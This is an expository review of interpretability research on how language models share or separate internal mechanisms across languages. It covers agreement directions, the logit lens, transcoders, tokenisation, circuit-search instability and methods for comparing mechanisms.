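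- In number agreement, the subject determines the verb, as in "The man near the cabinet is".
- In gender agreement, a name determines a later pronoun, as in "Mary lied because she".
- In object extraction, an earlier word determines whether the verb still needs an object. After "I know that she saw", the model should expect one, perhaps beginning with "the". After "I know what she saw", it should not, because "what" is already the object.

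The researchers looked for a controlling direction at each layer and at several positions in the sentence, then applied it to 100 new sentence pairs in each language. Directions from one language affected the other languages more than the controls did, but less than they affected their own. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, whereas fact edits rarely transferred between scripts in Ifergan and colleagues' experiments. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, but a difference in script does not prevent a model from sharing grammatical mechanisms across languages.

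Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured typological distance by comparing syntactic properties, such as word order, listed in a database. They then fitted a statistical model to the transfer scores at nine combinations of construction and position. Greater distance was associated with weaker transfer in all nine, with coefficients from −0.32 to −1.04. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. For number and gender agreement, transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer in general only at some positions and in some models. For object extraction, there was no significant difference.

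Some languages acted as hubs, meaning that directions found in them worked well in other languages and vice versa. The hubs tended to be the languages whose grammar was, on average, most similar to that of the others. The correlations were 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three constructions, but each came from only 7 to 13 languages.

Boguraev and colleagues cite the effect of typological distance as evidence that their directions do more than match translated words. This argument is weak, because related languages also share more vocabulary and tokens, and these measures of similarity are correlated in their data. Matching words could therefore produce the same pattern. Their control with new verb labels is better evidence against word matching.

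Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found a similar pattern by a different method in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each grammatical rule, they selected the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, the sets for agreement in English and Russian overlapped by 10% on average, and those for English and Chinese by 2.2%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 1%. The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because the rules differed as well as the languages. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, and the Chinese tests instead used pronouns and classifiers (words that link a number to a noun).

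A second analysis compared one rule, subject–verb number agreement, across 57 languages. Overlap again increased with syntactic similarity. In a larger set of 90 languages, it ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. These figures show which units respond to the same kind of error, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether disabling one language's units affects performance in another.

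Experiments that disabled units within English help to answer whether grammar as a whole has one mechanism. Across seven models and 67 English rules, disabling a rule's own units lowered accuracy on that rule by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 rules. Different kinds of agreement shared many units, while rules about quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", shared few even with one another. A model therefore seems to have several grammatical mechanisms within English, and whether languages share a mechanism has to be asked separately for each one.

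### What partial transfer means

An agreement direction found in English works better in Italian than the controls do, but not as well as it works in English. The mechanisms for agreement in the two languages are therefore neither identical nor unrelated.

Suppose a swap in English reverses nine-to-one odds, which gives a score of about 4.4, as in the earlier example. Half that score in Italian would mean the odds fell ninefold, from nine to one in favor of "è" to even between "è" and "sono". The English direction would have removed the model's preference for the singular without creating one for the plural.

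Several internal arrangements could produce this result. The two languages might represent number along different but related directions. If the directions are at an angle θ, and the two Italian sentences differ only in number, then swapping along the English direction produces this fraction of the full change along the Italian one:

fraction = cos²θ

The fraction is a half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so even a 60-degree angle would suggest shared structure. Partial transfer would then come from a representation that is similar but not identical in the two languages.

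The languages might instead use the same number direction but different components after it, as English and Spanish partly do in Gemma 2B. The English direction would then change the number signal completely, and the loss would occur when the model turns the signal into an Italian verb. Or Italian might have two routes to the verb, one shared with English and one of its own. The swap would change the first route while the second continued to support the original answer. This would be degeneracy within Italian, similar to the two ways GPT-2 detects a repeated name.

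An average score can also hide differences between sentences. The English direction might work fully when the subject and verb are adjacent but fail when other words separate them, which is plausible given the two patterns Mueller and colleagues found. Scores for individual sentences would show whether this happens.

Distinguishing the other explanations would take further interventions. A researcher could find the Italian direction separately and measure its angle to the English one. They could also remove the shared direction while the model processes Italian. If the model still chose the right verb, it would have to be using another mechanism.

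## What decides whether languages share machinery?

The grammar experiments show that languages share some mechanisms but not others, and they don't explain why. Researchers have proposed three main causes: the mixture of languages in the training text, the way a model splits each script into tokens, and the limited number of parameters that all the languages must share. Much of the debate has been about English, which makes up most of the training text of many models. These models might handle every other language through English.

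### English or a language-neutral space

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this idea on Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" (flower) into Chinese, and used the logit lens to read off the most probable next word at each layer. For Chinese, they chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could compare the two versions directly. In the first half of the layers, neither version had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

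This looks like translation through English, but the logit lens cannot establish that. It multiplies a layer's vector h by a vector u for each word in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) is proportional to exp(u·h)

The lens assigns word probabilities to every vector, even one that does not stand for a word. Suppose a language-neutral vector for the concept of a flower scores 8 for "flower" and 6 for 花. The lens would make "flower" about seven times as probable as 花 (e² ≈ 7.4), although the vector is only somewhat closer to the English word.

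The lens also misses any part of h that is perpendicular to the word vectors. Wendler and colleagues found that, until layer 70 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model, the internal vectors aligned only about 20% as well with the vocabulary as a typical word vector does. The figure rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant. They conclude that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which also uses the logit lens, presents evidence that models favour English representations more generally.

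The Anthropic researchers who traced the "opposite of small" prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested for shared features more directly by inserting features from English prompts while the model processed French and Chinese ones. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, it gave the opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Swapping the features that detect the prompt's language changed the language of the answer.

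The model can therefore use the same features for the operation and for the word it applies to, whatever the language. But the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in the original English prompt to change the answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the model behaves at normal strengths.

However, the shared features for largeness acted more directly on the English output word, while French and Chinese depended more on extra features that select a word in the right language. A model can thus have language-neutral features in the middle and English as its default output, which would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found that swapping activations affected English differently from German in two of the models it studied, and suggests that this may be because English itself represents meaning in a relatively neutral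 way.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids training a second network to find features. Their 54 prompts asked for the opposites of six words, such as "hot" and "big", in nine languages. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to the answer, then measured how well that contribution separated, for example, Chinese prompts from the rest. The score is the probability that the neuron contributes more to a random Chinese prompt than to a random prompt in another language. A score of 0.5 means the contribution does not separate the prompts, and 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly.

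Hundreds of neurons strongly indicated the language, and tens indicated the word's meaning or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. The language neurons were spread throughout the network, with many more in the final layers. The neurons for meaning were in the early and middle layers, and those for scale were only in the middle. This arrangement is similar to Claude's, although the model came from another company and was studied with a different method.

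Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for "opposite" that worked on every prompt. This is only a minor discrepancy with Claude, which used a group of features for this relation. More seriously, the test had only one question for each word in each language, so a neuron that responds to the French word for "opposite" would look like a neuron for French in general.

### Changing the mixture of training languages

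Studies of finished models like these cannot show whether the training text gives English its special position. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, therefore trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used four mixtures, in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text and the other four languages shared the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with about 69 million on simple children's stories. All the models used a tokeniser built from equal amounts of each language, so that the mixture would not affect how they split words.

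To find features, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input to an MLP block, turns it into a few active features, and uses them to predict the block's output. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later blocks. With hₗ as the input to the block in layer l, the two steps are:

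zₗ = ReLU(Wₗhₗ + bₗ)

m̂ₖ = D₁ₖz₁ + D₂ₖz₂ + … + Dₖₖzₖ + cₖ

Here zₗ is the list of feature values in layer l, and m̂ₖ is the predicted output of the block in layer k. The tables W and D hold learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. If the model uses the same piece of information in layers 4 to 8, one feature can represent it throughout, which makes the causal graph much simpler.

Harrasse and colleagues then measured how evenly each feature is active across the five languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of its activity in each language, its multilingual score is:

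H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in two languages and inactive in the rest scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The same pattern appeared with every mixture and in Llama-3.2-1B. Causal graphs for individual prompts also showed groups of multilingual features in the middle layers and mostly language-specific ones on either side. Even in the model trained on 90% English, some graphs had no group of English features in the late layers, so the model does not always seem to go through English.

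The researchers also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its scores rose and fell in the same way, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that a shared middle does not require English. The researchers call the shared middle "a fundamental architectural property", but the experiment does not establish that, because the result without English comes from one model and the networks that showed the pattern have broadly similar designs. In the 4-layer models, all the layers had similar scores, so the pattern seems to need a certain depth or size.

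The score measures only whether a feature is active in several languages, not whether it has the same function in each. A feature for punctuation could score close to 1.

As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The non-English languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. The training text may therefore determine how close the shared space is to each language, even if it has little influence on whether such a space develops.

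A language's dominance also seems to affect how the model chooses its output language. In the late layers, each language had a small set of features that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. Switching off one language's set and adding another's raised the ranking of words in the second language, though getting the exact word usually took further changes. Dominant languages had fewer of these features. This fits the idea that English is Claude's default, because a model should need fewer signals to select the language it would use anyway.

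A model can share machinery between languages only if it has seen enough text in each. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared models' internal activity on matching English and Mandarin sentences. Shared activity beyond the baseline was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English, and higher in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. GPT-2 is also much older and smaller than these models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mix of training languages.

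### Script and tokenisation

Languages with different scripts usually have few tokens in common, so the first layers receive different inputs even when two sentences mean the same thing. The number of tokens per word also matters, because a model can look up a single-token word immediately but has to assemble a word that is split into several tokens.

Harrasse and colleagues built their tokeniser from equal amounts of each language, but it still often split Arabic words into small fragments. The model used its first layers, up to about layer 3, to put these words back together, and the links to the most important groups of features were weaker. When the tokeniser kept words whole, features in the first layer sometimes already connected words with the same meaning in different languages. Equal amounts of training text therefore don't guarantee that a model will process every language in the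 same way. However, the researchers used only one tokeniser, so they could not show how much better the model would do in Arabic with another.

To see what the weaker languages lacked, they trained copies of a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked for the features that changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, which turn shared content into words of a particular language. This fits the late errors that Wang and colleagues found in factual recall. But the late layers act most directly on word choice, so further training on one language might change them most in any case. The location of the changes is therefore only indirect evidence of what the weaker languages lacked.

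Tokenisation may also explain part of the apparent detour through English. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the word's probability rose in the middle layers as early as that of its English translation. With German, French and Russian words, the probability of the English translation still rose first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words. The evidence is thin, since Chinese differs from the other three languages in many other ways.

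Differences in script limited the transfer of factual edits, but they seem to matter less in larger models. The Anthropic researchers compared the features active on translated paragraphs and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet.

### Limited capacity

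Anthropic found that larger models share more circuitry between languages than smaller ones do. Small models may share less because they cannot learn the abstract features that languages could share. Limited capacity can't be the whole reason that languages share components, because larger models have more room for separate mechanisms, but it may still encourage sharing in models of a given size.

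Limited capacity could also make a model worse in each of its languages. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, looked for this effect in 24 models: ten for English, ten for Spanish and four multilingual. All were from older families related to BERT, which process a whole sentence at once. The researchers needed such models because, in their Spanish sentences, the word that settles the meaning comes after the ambiguous word.

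Each item was a pair of sentences that shared an ambiguous word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the word's two uses were for 672 English pairs and 812 Spanish pairs. The researchers measured the distance between a model's two vectors for the word and calculated how much of the variation in the ratings it explained. At comparable sizes and depths, the multilingual models' vectors explained less of the variation than the monolingual models' vectors did, and this gap is the multilingual penalty.

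Trott and Rivière then examined three ways a multilingual model might run short of capacity. It might have less room to spread out the vectors of any one language, making different meanings harder to separate. Its attention heads might attend less to the word that shows which meaning is intended, such as "marinated". Or its vocabulary might contain fewer whole words from each language, so that it has to split more words into pieces.

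| Possible limit | English | Spanish | Relation to performance with all three considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors less evenly spread | Found | Found | More even spread went with better performance |
| Less attention to the disambiguating word | Not found | Found, mainly in later layers | More attention went with worse performance |
| Words split into more tokens | Found | Found | More tokens went with worse performance |

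Together, the three measures accounted for the penalty. Once the analysis included them, adding information about whether a language model was multilingual no longer improved the statistical model's predictions. Attention to the disambiguating word fell only in Spanish, so similar performance losses in two languages may have different correlates.

The attention result is hard to interpret because, with the other measures held constant, models that attended more to the disambiguating word did worse. The lower attention in Spanish therefore cannot straightforwardly explain the penalty there. Attention from the most strongly attending head may be a poor measure of how a model uses context, or better models may use many heads for this.

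The study is correlational, as its authors emphasise. Splitting words into more tokens could change both the spread of the vectors and the pattern of attention, in which case those two changes would be side effects of a single cause. The study included only four multilingual models, so some unmeasured difference could also be responsible. It also measured performance without testing whether English and Spanish use the same components, so it is better evidence about the drawbacks of multilingual training than about what causes sharing.

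### Models that never trained together

All three proposed causes concern languages that compete or cooperate within one model. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) instead compared models each trained on a single language. They mainly used Goldfish, a family of small models with the same design but separate training texts, vocabularies and weights. For nine languages, they gave the models translations of the same sentences and compared the resulting vectors.

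The average CKA similarity at the last layer was 0.78 for matching sentences from one test collection and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Similarity increased with the amount of training text and was higher between languages with similar syntax. Results were similar for five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, with 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

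Zhou and colleagues next looked for a way to convert one model's vectors into another's. If X holds the English vectors and Y the French ones for the same sentences, they sought the table W that makes this as small as possible:

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

Under this condition, W can rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors but cannot stretch or bend it. W was fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages and tested on about 1,000 others. With W applied, the nearest vector in the second language belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible conversions brought the vectors closer together on average, but the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation less often.

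Models can therefore develop similar arrangements of meanings for different languages without joint training. Text in different languages describes the same world, so predicting it may favour similar distinctions in any language. Joint training probably adds a common set of coordinates. Two separate models can represent France in different directions without performing worse, but in a multilingual model the same later weights process both languages, so it is useful to represent France in the same direction in each.

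Similar geometry would not by itself show a similar mechanism. The two adding machines described earlier follow different steps but produce the same sums. If each stored its answers as points on a line, the two sets of points would match perfectly after a rotation. In language models too, a match may reflect what the sentences mean more than how the models process them.

Besides comparing geometry, the researchers ran a causal test. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", took its vectors for "France", rotated them and inserted them into the German model in place of those for another country. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases. Across five target languages, the success rate ranged from 66% to 85%, compared with 76% to 98% when the vectors came from the target model itself. Random vectors succeeded about half the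 time, and unrotated English vectors succeeded less often than that.

This shows that the German model can use content from the English one, but the standard was loose. Any rise in probability counted, even if the model still preferred another answer. The researchers also chose the starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, to get the clearest effect. With a fixed starting layer, the rotation still did better than random vectors on all seven kinds of fact tested between English and German, though the difference was clear for only four.

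Even a perfect result would not show whether the two models retrieve capitals by the same steps. The replacement continued from the starting layer to the last one, so the English model may already have added "Paris" to its vectors for "France". In that case the German model only had to read it. Or the German model may have received only the country's identity and found the capital in its own way. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the attention heads and MLP blocks that each model uses, as Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-2 and CPM.

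## When are different-looking circuits really the same mechanism?

If circuit searches on English and Chinese prompts return circuits with little overlap, the model may have a separate mechanism for each language, or the searches may have returned two descriptions of one mechanism. The second possibility is the main objection to claims of degeneracy based on circuits. A model often has several connections that can carry the same information. A search that keeps as few connections as possible will keep one of them and drop the rest, and a small change in the prompts can alter which one it keeps.

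### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In June 2026, Makou and colleagues tested this by searching for circuits many times on the same task. In each prompt, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should then predict the target. The words are unrelated, so the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the five-word sequence and copy the word that followed it.

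The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They made four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency. For each condition, they ran three searches on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits in total.

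Their search method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and tests one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which other random words replace the five repeated words. If this changes the model's output by less than a fixed threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Each removal changes the network used in the next test, so early removals affect later ones.

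The circuits initially appeared to depend on word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the Jaccard scores were 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands, a small gap but more than chance would explain. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands solved 92% of prompts from the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands solved only 72% of prompts from the rarer ones. On their own, these results might suggest that rare words need extra components.

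Other results suggest that the circuits don't use different mechanisms. On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance.

Even for the same band, only 21% to 27% of the connections in the largest model turned up in all three searches, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's prompts. A second search method found substantially different connections, and its circuits again had no consistent advantage on their own band. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that the structural differences between circuits don't correspond to differences in what they compute.

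Two of their other tests are less convincing. In one, they took a strict core of only the connections found in all five conditions and added a circuit's band-specific connections. This raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the circuit's own band. But the gains on a circuit's own band match the whole difference in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit. The added connections therefore seem to include many that several bands share, which makes the transfer less surprising.

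In the other test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. However, the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the vector may already contain the answer, so two different mechanisms could pass this test.

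The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. These circuits also transferred well between bands, but rarer words no longer gave consistently larger circuits.

### Testing connections or whole components

Whether a circuit seems complete depends on how researchers test it. Suppose a search selects one of the 50 connections, or edges, that leave a head. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge intact and corrupts the other 49. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge, so it tests a larger circuit than the search found.

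In the largest Pythia model, the strict core solved about 12% of the prompts at edge level and about 97% at source level. That gap of 85 percentage points compares with 22 points in the smallest model. Someone who used only source-level evaluation would have thought the strict core was nearly the whole mechanism.

Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits, because it treats circuits with different connections from the same heads as identical. Similarly, counts of shared heads, such as the earlier one for English and Chinese, can show that two languages use the same heads, but not that information passes between those heads in the same way.

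### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, using a cue at the start of each prompt to set which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

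Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that these six networks used different parts for the two rules.

The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Transfer efficiency was about −6% between rules, compared with 81% to 99% between frequency bands.

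The two rules were easy to tell apart because they used largely separate parts. Two languages might share most of a circuit and differ in a single step, which would be harder to detect. The search also keeps or removes each connection for the entire prompt, so circuits that use the same connection at different positions look more alike than they are. This was a limited problem for the copying prompts, which all had the same layout, but it could matter more for languages with different word orders.

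### Why word frequency matters when comparing languages

The study varied word frequency, not language, and used only words in unaccented Latin letters, so it does not show that the differences researchers find between English and Chinese circuits are spurious. But most comparisons between languages also compare common words with rare ones.

Llama 2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese, so an English word would appear about 690 times as often as a Chinese word that makes up the same share of its language's text. Makou and colleagues' four frequency bands together cover only about a 150-fold range (each covers a factor of about 3.5, and 3.5⁴ ≈ 150). An English–Chinese comparison in Llama 2 can therefore involve a larger frequency difference than the one that changed the Pythia circuits.

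Word frequency also affects processing. Measured with the logit lens, the Pythia models reached their final prediction 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. In a multilingual study, a delay like this could look like an extra step for the weaker language, such as translation from English.

To separate the effect of language from that of word frequency, a researcher could compare Chinese words with English words that are equally rare in the training text. They could also compare common and rare English words. If the circuits for those differ as much as the English and Chinese circuits do, the difference need not be due to language. A fixed correction for frequency would not work, because the effect of frequency on circuit size in the copying task did not recur in the agreement task.

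### Several explanations of one small network

Even a search that checks every possible circuit may not find a unique mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with a network small enough to examine almost completely. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. There are at least two ways to do this:

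| A | B | First method: A or B | First method: not both | First method: both conditions hold | Second method: A without B | Second method: B without A | Second method: either condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute the function perfectly alone. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

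So many interpretations are possible because researchers have to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if the cut-off is 0.25 and "A and B" if it is 0.75.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with the two methods in the table and looking for neurons that could hold each method's intermediate values. They found 159 placements of these values that passed a causal test perfectly, meaning every swap of internal values had the effect the method predicted. Both methods had such placements, so a perfect score did not show which method the network used.

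As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the functions had to share neurons. These are toy networks with very few distinct inputs, and a language model's more varied inputs could rule out many interpretations. But no one has established that the problem disappears in larger models, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents a theorem that a single task can have disjoint circuits.

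Several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a model, but a claim of degeneracy requires evidence of more than one mechanism. If one researcher fits an explanation to a model's English runs and another fits a different explanation to its Chinese runs, both could succeed even though the model uses the same mechanism in both languages. To find out whether the mechanisms differ, the researchers would need to test both explanations in both languages, using an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

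### The same ability in different layers

Separately trained models are also difficult to compare because components with the same function can be in different locations. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied nine versions of Pythia-14M, trained on the same text from different random starting points. They tested each model on ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in the earlier example of "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb".

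All nine models improved sharply at similar points in training, although their final scores varied. The head that attended most from "lamb" to the word before it was in layer 3 in about half of the models and in layer 4 in the others. Rivière and Trott suggest that different mechanisms may support the same ability, even in models with the same design and training text.

A difference of one layer is weak evidence that two models use different mechanisms, and a head's attention pattern alone does not show that the model needs that head. Rivière and Trott found that disabling heads in the main release of Pythia-14M made it worse at the task, but they did not disable heads in the nine reseeded versions.

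The main model provides better evidence of different methods. Two of its heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the word before "lamb". When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", while the other attended mainly to "of". The heads therefore follow different rules that give the same result in the original sentences. Disabling the first head did more damage early in training, and disabling the second did more damage later. The same change of wording could show whether the key heads in the nine reseeded models follow the same rule in different layers or follow different rules.

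### Shared components with different signals

It is also possible to make the opposite error and treat shared components as proof of a shared mechanism. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined the information that passes between components. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a score:

score = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

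Here x and y are the vectors at the first and second tokens. The head's weights determine the pairs of directions u and v, and σ is the strength of each pair. Since x and y are sums of the outputs of earlier components, the researchers can divide the score into contributions from each component along each direction, which they call signals. Their method removes the most influential signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced those signals. This gives a circuit for a single prompt.

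They first used the name-choosing task in English. GPT-2 small used the same name-mover head for "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as for prompts that began with "John and Mary". But the signals that directed this head's attention were quite different, and pointed in partly opposite directions. According to automatically generated descriptions, the model marked "Mary" as the second item in a pair when her name came second, and relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. One language model wrote these descriptions and another scored them, so they are only suggestive.

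Franco and colleagues then tested mGPT and Gemma-2 2B on versions of the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but many of the signals were specific to one language. The circuits in mGPT clustered first by the order of the names and then by language, while those in Gemma clustered by language. A list of active components would not show these patterns.

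Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma. Each correlation came from only six language pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the multilingual analysis suggestive.

Different signals do not prove different mechanisms, either. The method removes signals one at a time until it reaches a threshold, so its choice among similar signals could be as arbitrary as ACDC's choice among connections. The prompts also contain different words, which could change the signals without changing the procedure. In mGPT, reordering the names affected the circuits more than changing the language did. A causal test would be to replace the Spanish signals entering a head with the English ones and check whether the model still chooses the right name.

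### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a method that does not rely on any single circuit. They define two models as interpretively equivalent if they carry out the same high-level algorithm, and their test does not require specifying that algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

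To compare two models, they make variants of each by altering components that do not matter for the task, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, and check whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. After many rounds, they calculate:

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Here p₁ is the proportion of rounds in which the first model is closer to its own variant than to the other model, and p₂ is the same for the second model. If both models are always closer to their own variants, the score is 0. If each is closer to its own variant in only half the rounds, the score is 1. The score is also 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so it is safer to look at p₁ and p₂ as well.

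Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method separated networks that performed almost equally well but worked differently, and it gave intermediate scores to related algorithms.

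On the name-choosing task, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

The method still depends on circuit discovery, because researchers need to know which components they can safely alter. Sun and Toneva's theoretical guarantee is also weaker when the algorithm is described very generally, since very different networks can fit the description. Their experiments compare models rather than languages. To compare languages, one could treat a model's English and Chinese runs as two models and give them translated sentences, but this would need its own calibration.

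### Separating the model from the method

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ: the circuit search may be unstable, several small circuits may describe one mechanism equally well, or the model may contain several independent routes. Their results support the first two explanations. The results are also compatible with independent routes, but only disabling several circuits in the same model would provide specific evidence for them.

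For two languages, a researcher could begin by running several searches in each and testing the English circuits on Chinese prompts at edge level. If they work as well as the Chinese circuits, their different structure is not evidence of separate mechanisms. The researcher could then disable each language's circuits, first separately and then together. In the clearest cases, the results would be:

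| What the model contains | English circuits disabled | Chinese circuits disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Both languages fail | Both languages fail | Both languages fail |
| A separate mechanism for each language | Only English fails | Only Chinese fails | Both languages fail |
| Two independent routes that both languages can use | Neither language fails | Neither language fails | Both languages fail |

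Partly shared mechanisms would give intermediate results. The researcher would also have to check that the model could still do unrelated tasks in both languages, because disabling a part required for every Chinese sentence would cause a failure that has little to do with the mechanism under study.

The copying experiment already includes part of this test. When Makou and colleagues removed any one of the 75 circuits and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to zero or almost zero. If the network had a fully separate copying route outside the circuit, that route should have kept working. The models may still have alternative connections for parts of the task, but the results show no sign of a complete second mechanism.

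If a model still performs the task after losing one circuit, it has another route available but may not normally use it, as with GPT-2's backup name movers. This result would not distinguish degeneracy from redundancy either, since two identical copies of a mechanism would also produce the results in the last row of the table. To show degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense, researchers would have to establish that the two routes differ in structure, ideally by finding conditions in which one fails and the other still works.

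## Where do hidden differences between languages show up?

A user who asks a model a question in Telugu has little reason to care which internal mechanism produces the answer, as long as it is right. The mechanism matters when conditions change and the system keeps working in one language but fails in another. For example, a user might ask an unfamiliar kind of question, or a developer might train the model further or add a safety monitor built on English examples.

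### Reasoning in the language of the question

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that four open models often did so in English or Chinese, whatever the language of the question. In the two largest, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the working was in a different language from the answer over 90% of the time. The answer was usually in the user's language, so someone who read only the answer would not notice the switch.

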